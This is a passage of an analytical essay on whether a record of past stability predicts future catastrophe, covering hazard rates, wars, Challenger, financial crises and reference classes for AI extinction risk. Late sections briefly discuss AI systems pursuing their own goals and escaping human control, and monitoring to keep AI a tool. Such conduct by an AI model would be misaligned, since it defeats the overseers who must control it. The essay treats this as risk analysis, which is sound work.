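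Even that defender would have to accept that the strict shadow applies only to uncertainty about a rate that all planets share, such as the rate of vacuum decay. If some planets are dangerous and others are safe, most surviving observers live on the safe ones, as the table shows. Our survival is then evidence that the Earth is one of the safe ones, even if we compare ourselves only with observers at our own stage. For vacuum decay, the dispute makes little practical difference, because the risk in any one century is tiny either way. When Thomas counts our survival as evidence, the 95% lower limit on the average interval rises from Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion.

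Thomas's argument also means that the limits Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from 200,000 years of human survival need no correction for selection.

### Failed forecasts and near misses

Some people still accept the anthropic shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. Turchin is more worried that a natural catastrophe is long overdue and that a small human action could set it off. The shadow alone can't support this worry, because a catastrophe with a constant hazard rate is never overdue. Turchin also has to show that some danger has been building up.

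The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the anthropic shadow to AI. It answers people who compare AI forecasts with failed prophecies of doom by arguing that we would always find such prophecies to have failed, because nobody would be left to record a success. By this reasoning, no forecast of extinction could ever lose credibility, however silly it was. The argument also applies only to disasters that kill everyone. Most past forecasts of doom, including Morgenthau's warning of nuclear war, described events that would have left many survivors.

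Taylor relays a related point from Michael Vassar that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If the risk of nuclear war had been very high, we should therefore expect to find one in our past. A reader of the blog post makes a similar point about asteroids and volcanoes, which seem to have brought humanity close to extinction rarely, if ever. If the risk of extinction had been high, we should normally find near misses in our past, even though we could not have survived to observe an extinction.

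The same is true of many possible AI catastrophes. If AI killed a third of humanity, or left people alive but permanently without control of their future, there would be plenty of witnesses. The fact that nobody has witnessed either is ordinary evidence, however one reasons about observers.

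## When does past stability stop being a guide?

A record of stability stops being a guide when the cause of the stability changes, or when that cause was always going to end it. Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives the standard example. Domestic animals learn to expect food from the person who usually feeds them, but the man who has fed a chicken all its life finally wrings its neck.

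After 100 days of meals, Laplace's rule would have put the chicken's chance of being fed the next day at 101 in 102, and this estimate was at its highest on the morning the chicken died. The record was accurate, but the inference failed because the farmer was feeding the chicken in order to eat it. Someone who wanted a pet would have fed it just as regularly, so the 100 meals had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two motives. The fate of last year's chickens would have been much better evidence.

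Russell recommended learning from experience by looking for the more general law behind a regularity. The rule that unsupported objects fall has exceptions, such as balloons, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both why stones fall and why balloons rise. For a record of stability, this means asking what has kept the system stable and whether it still does.

### Adding up the causes

When several independent causes could each produce a catastrophe, the total hazard rate is the sum of their separate rates. Over a long record, each cause counts only for the years in which it was present. If causes with rates r₁, r₂ and so on were present for t₁, t₂ and so on years, the chance of no catastrophe is

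exp(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …)).

A recent cause has a small t, so it can have a high rate without making a quiet record surprising.

Suppose that all natural causes together give humanity a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, and that 80 years ago a new cause added a chance of 1 in 1,000.

| Cause | Chance per year | Years present | Rate × years so far | Rate × next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
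| Natural causes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| New cause | 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The chance of surviving the 200,000 years is exp(−0.28), or 76%, compared with 82% without the new cause. The likelihood ratio is 1.08, so humanity's survival is almost no evidence against a cause that now accounts for 99.9% of the danger. The chance of extinction in the next century is about 9.5%. Someone who treated the 200,000 years as one uniform record would have estimated 0.15% using the highest rate that the rule of three allows.

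New technology can also remove old dangers, such as by letting people deflect an asteroid. That would hardly lower the risk in this example, because natural causes contribute only 0.01% over the century.

Causes can also combine. A nuclear war might destroy the hospitals and laboratories needed to contain an epidemic. This is a modern example of Sedgwick's point that constant laws can have more violent effects in new arrangements. Whether AI is a new cause or a new form of an old one depends on what we compare it with.

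### Constant, falling and rising hazards

The hazard from a single cause can also change as a system ages. The systems in this table all have a 50% chance of surviving their first century, but very different prospects after that.

| How the hazard changes with age | Chance of surviving the first century | Chance of surviving the second, after surviving the first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of age | 50% | 75% |
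| Stays constant | 50% | 50% |
| Rises in proportion to age | 50% | 12.5% |

After 100 quiet years, the survivors all have the same record, so we can't tell from one survivor which row it belongs to. To find out, we need the lifespans of many similar systems. Our estimate of a hazard can also fall while the hazard itself stays the same, as in Ord's example of the unknown atom.

A risk that has fallen for years can also start to rise. According to *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020), a Roman emperor's risk of violent death was very high when he took the throne, fell for about 13 years, and then rose rapidly.

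### Do species become safer with age?

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that a group's risk of extinction hardly depends on how long it has existed. For many kinds of organism, he plotted on a logarithmic scale the number of groups that had survived to each age. If the risk is constant, the same fraction dies out in every interval and the plot is a straight line. Most of his plots were close to straight, but the slope varied. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) mentions that early trilobites, extinct sea animals with jointed shells, died out at about twice the rate of later ones.

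Van Valen explained the constant rate with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A species adapts, but its competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so it never gains a lasting advantage over them. If this is right, long survival doesn't make a species safer. That counts against Taleb's idea that things become more robust by surviving shocks, at least when the source of the shocks keeps changing.

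Later work has weakened the finding. Van Valen himself warned in *Taxonomic survivorship curves* (1979) that the usual analysis is biased when some groups can outlast the period under study. According to PaleoSynthesis' *Age-dependent extinction*, newer methods show that age often affects extinction risk, which is usually higher for young species. *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, by Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues, found this pattern throughout the last 145 million years, with species under four million years old the most vulnerable. But it also lists studies in which the risk rose with age, including studies of trilobites and North American mammals. A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable first guess for a species, but it does not always hold.

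Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which would be very young for a shark species. Kocáková and colleagues mention small populations and narrow ranges as possible reasons why young species die out. Neither applies to eight billion people living on nearly all the Earth's land, so our species' youth is less worrying than the comparison suggests.

### Do states grow fragile?

Marten Scheffer and colleagues compiled the lifespans of 324 premodern states and found in 2023 that states became more likely to end as they aged. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years. Because the risk to states stops rising, a few last much longer than usual.

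Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes that the pattern also appeared in a second database of 291 states and remained when the team left out dynasties (*Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, Bangladesh Post, 2025, reprinted from the BBC). He suggests that inequality, environmental damage or conflict among elites may build up over time, though lifespans alone can't show which of these matters. He acknowledges that historians disagree about when many states ended. The Byzantine Empire, for example, could have ended in 1453, in 1204 or in the seventh century. Some of the endings were only coups, and few resemble the catastrophes at issue here.

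Short-lived states may also be missing from the data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left no trace, or historians may have classified it as a revolt. One of the databases mostly sampled history once every 100 years, so it could easily miss a state that fell between two samples. Wand built a model in which the hazard never changes but the chance of entering the database grows with a state's age:

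share of recorded states ending at age t ∝ exp(−at) × (1 − exp(−bt)).

Here a is the constant hazard and b controls how quickly a state becomes likely to leave a record. The first factor makes short lives the most common, and the second removes most of them from the record. The product is low at first, rises to a peak and then declines, much as it would if young states were unusually safe. Wand's model fits the 324 states almost as well as the ageing model does. At best fit, the data are only about 1.7 times as probable under ageing. Wand presents this as a warning and does not claim to have refuted the original study.

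*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found no ageing among 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, close to the 207 that a constant hazard predicts. But if short-lived empires are missing from this list too, the true hazard must have been higher in the early years than it appears, and so must have fallen with age. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* finds that older states are less prone to instability, though they may be calmer for reasons other than age. So there is some evidence for rising, constant and falling hazards, and a state's age alone is a poor guide to its future.

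Ciliberti also looked for signs of decline, using the number of modern countries within an empire's borders as a rough measure of size. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they collapsed, so anyone judging them by their territory would have had no warning. Empires that lasted longer usually shrank before they collapsed.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) describe a smoother decline in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*. They fitted the territories of 14 empires with a curve in which the costs of administration grow exponentially until expansion turns into contraction. But they first removed several abrupt changes from the data because they thought these probably reflected how people had recorded the territory. One was Portugal's loss of 90% of its empire between 1820 and 1822. At least that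 loss seems to have been real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822. Lyell similarly explained away abrupt breaks in the rocks, and he was sometimes right. But a curve fitted to data with abrupt changes removed can't show that empires usually decline smoothly.

### The long peace

No war since 1945 has matched the scale of the world wars. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this long peace is part of a real and much older decline in violence. He attributes the decline to stronger states, trade, the spread of reason and growing sympathy for outsiders, among other things. If he is right, the risk of a great war has fallen, and we should be more reassured than the number of peaceful years alone would justify.

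Clauset (2019), *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the peace could be due to chance. It used the same data as his 2018 paper, which cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with a new war starting every 1.91 years on average. It counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
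|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed. Each war kept its starting date, but its death toll was drawn at random from the 95 real ones. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

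The 62% is the chance of such a peace at some point in 180 years. The chance of one in a specific period is lower. If large wars arrived at random at their average rate for those 180 years, we would expect 8.5 of them in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 15%. Someone who had an independent reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons, can fairly use the lower figure, but it is still weak evidence of a change.

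Clauset calculated that the postwar peace would have to last about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and adds that a model with data on who fought and why might shorten it. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly told Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that the very largest wars would have to stay absent for another 70 to 75 years, or about 150 in all, because they have averaged one or two per century. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 150 years without an event rules out a rate of two per century or more at 95% confidence.

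The wait is so long partly because the sizes of wars vary enormously. Clauset compares them to a population in which most people are 17 centimetres tall and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass many short ones in a row and could easily conclude that giants no longer existed. *Forecasting* (2020) cites an analysis by Cirillo and Taleb for the view that a few decades of relative peace "means nothing statistically". It also quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who in the century before the two world wars thought wars were becoming rarer and marvelled at the nearly forty years of peace that preceded the Crimean War.

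*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists other studies that find a possible break in the pattern of war around 1950 or 1965. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Pinker divides deaths by world population, and Clauset objects that this almost guarantees an apparent decline, because the population has grown so much. Dividing by population also implies that a war in Yemen would become less deadly if Canada's population doubled. Clauset's objection is a good one if we want to know whether the causes of war have changed, but deaths per head are the right measure for estimating the chance of losing a large share of humanity.

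A test that fails to detect a change doesn't show that nothing has changed, especially when it covers only 95 wars. Pinker may well be right, but the evidence for his view has to come mainly from the causes he describes. Even if nuclear weapons have kept the peace, as some argue, they have also made the worst possible war far deadlier.

### When success raises the risk

Sometimes people make a system more dangerous because it has not failed yet. The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. Hot gas should never have reached the rings, but it damaged one on the second flight, in 1981, and others on later flights. The shuttle returned safely every time, and NASA managers gradually accepted the damage. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather would make the rings less able to seal. NASA launched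 *Challenger* the next morning anyway. A joint leaked, and all seven people on board died.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, described the managers' reasoning in an appendix to its report. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam of a new bridge. The engineers had not designed the beam to crack, so the crack showed that they did not understand the bridge and could not be sure the next crack would stop at the same depth.

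Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before the disaster gave little evidence about which figure was right, because the chance of that many successes in a row was 79% at the engineers' figure and 99.98% at the managers', a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

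So the managers mistook a short run of successes for strong evidence, and they used it to justify flying in conditions that the earlier flights had not tested. Those conditions could increase the danger even if the rings were no worse than before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the managers' gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalization of deviance.

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm has a similar effect on financial markets.

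1. After a crisis, borrowers and lenders are cautious, and most borrowers can repay their debts out of their income.
2. In a long calm, few borrowers default, so lenders relax their terms and those who borrow more earn higher profits.
3. More borrowers can then pay only the interest and have to keep replacing old loans with new ones. Some can't pay even the interest and depend on rising prices.
4. A modest fall in prices or rise in interest rates, which the cautious borrowers would have survived, now causes widespread defaults.

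For example, suppose a bank holds $10 of its own money for every $100 of assets, so a 10% fall in their value would wipe it out. After a calm decade, it holds only $4, so a 4% fall would be enough. If 10% falls happen once in 50 years and 4% falls once in 10, the bank's annual risk of failure has risen fivefold, even though the market is no more volatile and the bank's record of survival has grown longer.

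There is some evidence for Minsky's argument beyond individual crises. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) examined two centuries of data from many countries and found that lending tended to grow after periods of unusually low volatility, and that such periods helped to predict banking crises. The argument applies where people use the record to decide how much risk to take. It doesn't apply to asteroids, which don't become more likely to hit Earth because people have stopped worrying about them.

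### When experience lowers the risk

Commercial aviation is the best example of experience making something safer. According to *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, one passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years.

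Flying became safer because people kept changing the aircraft, the training and the rules. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults show up, often in incidents that kill nobody. Aircraft carry recorders that usually survive a crash, and investigators publish what they find. Pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. Regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of the same type. NASA also had repeated warnings of a shuttle fault that had not yet killed anyone, but it treated them as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. How people respond to near misses therefore matters, as well as how many safe years they have had.

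Even aviation's safety record did not cover a new cause of crashes. Boeing's 737 had been in service for about 50 years when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Older 737s did not have this software, so their record contained no information about its risks.

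Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software. The industry could learn from these crashes because each destroyed only one aircraft, and plenty of people were still alive to investigate the cause.

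## Which past record, if any, is the right comparison for AI?

The 737 MAX belonged to at least two reference classes. It was a 737, a model with a long safe record, but it was also an aircraft with new software that had almost no record, and that software was the part that failed.

AI is harder to match to a past record. People compare it with railways, the first humans and failed prophecies of doom, and their prior for catastrophe depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

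### Six comparisons for one forecast

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff worked out what six reference classes imply about artificial general intelligence that outperforms people at almost everything. The priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources.

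| Reference class | Average chance of extinction over 50 years | Average share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | no estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 34% to 69% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Governments and companies | no estimate | 20% |

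The figure for AI's share of the economy is a range because the published average, 30.5%, must be a mistake, since it is lower than every estimate it is based on. The 14% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff uses as a substitute.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough. He gives the most weight to the arrival of new species, followed by other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered germs. Those two classes differ by a factor of about 1,200, so an average of them doesn't describe either one.

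A share of resources is also different from a probability of catastrophe. An average of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI ends up controlling everything, or a certainty that it manages a fifth of the economy on our behalf. Only the first is a risk of AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control to lie between his two ranges.

### Why the classes disagree

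The estimate from new species starts from the loss of about half the species of large animals, such as mammoths, after humans reached their lands. If AI will be to us what humans were to them, the prior is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaging the same extinction record over some 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

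How to measure time is a similar difficulty. Those extinctions took place over tens of thousands of years, so a typical 50-year period would have included almost none. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to calendar time and to time measured in computations, by which 50 years of AI could equal all of human history. Using only the computational measure would roughly double his estimate, and using only calendar time would cut it to almost nothing.

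The species comparison also assumes that intelligence mattered most. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. On islands, each mammal predator that people introduced raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no such effect. The newcomers' diet mattered more than their novelty, which suggests that the comparison with AI depends on what AI systems will try to do.

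The estimate from inventions has a different weakness. Freitas-Groff looked for past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None did, so the answer depends on the prior, as it did for the radiologists' new dye. He used the Jeffreys prior, a standard default that starts at 50%. After n harmless inventions, it gives the next one a chance of

1/(2n + 2).

His figures imply either nine broad kinds of threatening invention, which gives 5%, or about 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on whether dynamite and the hydrogen bomb count as one invention or two. Freitas-Groff thinks these numbers are probably too high, because they ignore everything else we know about how hard it is to wipe out humanity.

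Freitas-Groff has no class for failed forecasts of doom, though Mueller and others often argue from them. With the same formula, 1,000 failed prophecies would give the next one about a 0.05% chance of coming true. But a thousand sermons based on the same verse are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The class also measures how reliable people who raise alarms are, and they would have failed just as often if nobody had yet invented anything dangerous. The class is a reasonable guide when all we know about a forecast is that it predicts the end of the world. Once we know the forecaster's reasons, we should judge those, just as Caves used what he knew about dogs.

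### A history of false alarms

The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered warnings about AI in 2023 by appealing to earlier panics. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen traced the fear of new technology back to the myth of Prometheus. He conceded that fire can burn down cities, but said it also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. In a public debate, LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had thought passengers on a fast train wouldn't be able to breathe. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was new because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers 50 years earlier.

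Critics object that this list suffers from survivorship bias because it includes only technologies that turned out to be acceptably safe. People also warned about airships and certain pesticides and food additives, and they were right, so nobody puts those on a list of panics. If people had raised alarms about 50 technologies and been right about 10, a list of false alarms would have 40 entries and make the alarmists look wrong every time. Stories like Bretz's mislead in the opposite direction.

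The objection defeats the claim that people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technology, or at least shows that the list can't establish it. It is less effective against the narrower claim that no technology has killed a large share of humanity, which would still hold for a complete list that included airships and pesticides.

The narrower record of technologies that did not cause human extinction is reassuring only if many of them could have. Nobody feared that trains would kill everyone, and people could test the fear that passengers would be unable to breathe by running a train with a few aboard. Only inventions with a plausible route to extinction are relevant. If there have been nine kinds of these, and each had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there was still about a 1% chance that none would. Nuclear weapons, the most obvious candidate, still exist, so we don't yet know whether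 they will cause extinction.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case for continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They object to treating AI as a separate species, so they would reject the reference class Freitas-Groff weights most heavily.

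In their argument about speed, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people and organisations deciding to use them. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In an earlier study of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, which gives hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

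Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer a low prior for catastrophe, though people sometimes cite them in support of one. They write that AI risk has "no useful reference class", and they had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on numerical estimates of that risk. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". They use the history of technology to judge how fast AI will change society, not how likely it is to cause a disaster.

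Slow adoption also gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their optimism about misuse depends on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread through the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, and kept the internet open. But Kapoor and Narayanan describe the United States government's investment in resilience as underwhelming. So past technologies are a reassuring comparison only if people build defences as they did before and attacks leave them enough time.

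By November 2026 the position had shifted in emphasis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A new drug, for example, has to go through years of clinical trials even if AI discovers it in a day. They call institutions an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform to keep working. So they offer a cause for past stability but don't assume it will last without help.

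### Tool or rival?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replies that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, yet in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without formal approval from their hospitals. AI companies face even fewer obstacles when they use their own models for research.

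The choice of comparison matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems far more capable than today's. If it does, the slow spread of electricity through factories will be a poor guide, because electricity could not do the research needed to improve it. Progress could be very fast without a sudden jump, just as, in the group's comparison, Mount Everest's slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down.

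Kapoor and colleagues now take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks such as deciding what to research. In their first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. The result is relevant, but it covers only the agents of 2026, and the researchers intend to repeat the test with better ones.

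The other reply is that AI may act on goals of its own. Ordinary computer security can treat a spam filter as a tool because the filter may fail but won't plot against its user. An intelligence agency has to consider that its own staff may be working for the enemy, and the AI Futures Project thinks very capable AI will need the same caution. Freitas-Groff argues that killing every last person is very hard to do by accident, so something trying to do it would be more dangerous than an asteroid. On the other hand, people design AI systems and can inspect them, while mammoths had no such influence over humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing, monitoring and other forms of control to keep AI a tool.

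We don't have to choose one class outright. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI remains a tool, with the 0.005% risk of extinction that Freitas-Groff found for other alleged threats, and a 10% chance that it becomes a rival, with the 6.7% he found for new species. The combined risk is

0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 6.7% ≈ 0.67%.

Almost all of the total comes from the second term. If we lower the chance of a rival from 10% to 1%, the total falls to about 0.07%. I think the choice between reference classes is mostly a disagreement about whether people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals and escape control, and no amount of data on trains or mammoths can settle that.

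A broad base rate can also go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right, but this is only one example, and the AI Futures Project chose it because they were right. It mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 as a possible counterexample. The base-raters erred by still using the class of all new viruses when the evidence had already placed this one in the much smaller class of viruses spreading rapidly in several countries. To make the same argument about AI, someone would have to show that a dangerous process is already under way, or describe what we would observe when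 it started.

### The forecasting tournament

If reference classes can't settle the matter, we might ask whose judgement to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute explained in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that each group had some claim to know about humanity's future, the experts because they knew their subjects and the superforecasters because they had predicted near-term events accurately. From June to October the participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in stages and revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

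In this tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, as 80,000 Hours reports. The eightfold gap remained after months of argument, and a much larger gap remained after the later eight-week project by Rosenberg and colleagues.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

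| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes are far from independent, since faster progress in language models would raise them all together. If we treat them as a single surprise, they were only about 2.5 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65. Either way, the experts predicted AI progress more accurately.

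The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules: predict no change, or predict that current trends will continue. The no-change rule applies the argument from stability to forecasting. It scored well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a rule like this would also score perfectly on catastrophes every year until one occurred, so we can learn little about the size of the risk from its good record on such questions.

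### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The results on AI progress should make the superforecasters less confident about when powerful AI will arrive, but they provide much less evidence about what it will do. Suppose a forecaster's 0.38% came from a 50% chance that very powerful AI will arrive by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it will then cause extinction. Faster progress might reasonably raise the chance of arrival to 95%, which would raise the total to 0.72%. To get near the experts' 3%, the forecaster would also have to raise the chance that powerful AI causes extinction, and a mathematics medal is weak evidence about that. A forecaster who already expected powerful AI well before 2100 should hardly change the total.

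The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with how worried they had been about extinction, and the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens an otherwise sensible argument in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus. The reply defends numerical forecasts partly because they let us track who is consistently right about AI progress. Forecasts do let us track this, but so far the record hasn't helped us decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

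Waiting won't help much either, because survival until 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. The questions that resolve in 2030 should be more informative about the timing of powerful AI. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

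Newer estimates of catastrophe are higher but harder to compare. Hubinger's 2026 forecast of more than 10% within a decade is one person's opinion. The tournament combined many people's answers to a fixed question, and its organizers did not select participants for having newsworthy views.

### How small a chance is small enough?

Even a low probability of disaster may be too high to ignore. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely set it aside. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial from the same year that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as "fearmongering".

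Price points out that we already try harder to avoid the worse of two errors. An emergency room admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a threat to all of humanity would be about as bad as an error can be, so Price thinks those who want to dismiss it have the heavier burden of proof.

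Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how low an acceptable risk of extinction from AI might be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 30 million and is 38,000 times Price's limit. People on both sides of the tournament's main disagreement therefore gave estimates far above this limit.

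This argument is about what to do, and it gives no reason to raise the probability estimate. The possible loss is the same size whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million, so the stakes are not evidence for either. Pointing to the eight billion lives therefore doesn't answer doubts about the probability, and showing that the probability is probably below 1% isn't enough to conclude that we can ignore the risk. Governments, unlike geologists studying an ancient flood, have to consider the consequences of being wrong, but they should weigh the evidence by the same rules.

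A low bar for taking a danger seriously also does not justify every precaution against it. A policy that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save about three million expected lives if the superforecasters are right and 24 million if the experts are. A policy that had no effect on the risk would save nobody on either estimate and could still do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan object to strict controls on AI partly because they expect them to require ever more government power over research while delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Supporters of the controls have to answer that objection even if Price is right about the bar.

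## What does the record of AI itself show?

Four years without an AI catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 53%. If the risk had been 53% in every year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the chance of no catastrophe in four years would have been 0.47⁴, or about 5%. Hubinger's forecast works out to slightly more than 1% a year, about a fiftieth of the 53% limit.

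Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't tighten the limit, though sceptics could argue that the record is longer than it looks because people have used AI so many times. Suppose people have had a trillion exchanges with chatbots, spread evenly over the four years. The rule of three then puts the risk per exchange below 3 in a trillion. The next year would bring another 250 billion exchanges, and at 3 in a trillion each, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is again 53%.

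### What four quiet years can change

The record can still favour a low risk over a high one without excluding either. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that AI brings a 10% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66% if the higher figure is right and 99.6% if the lower one is. After four such years, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to about 40%.

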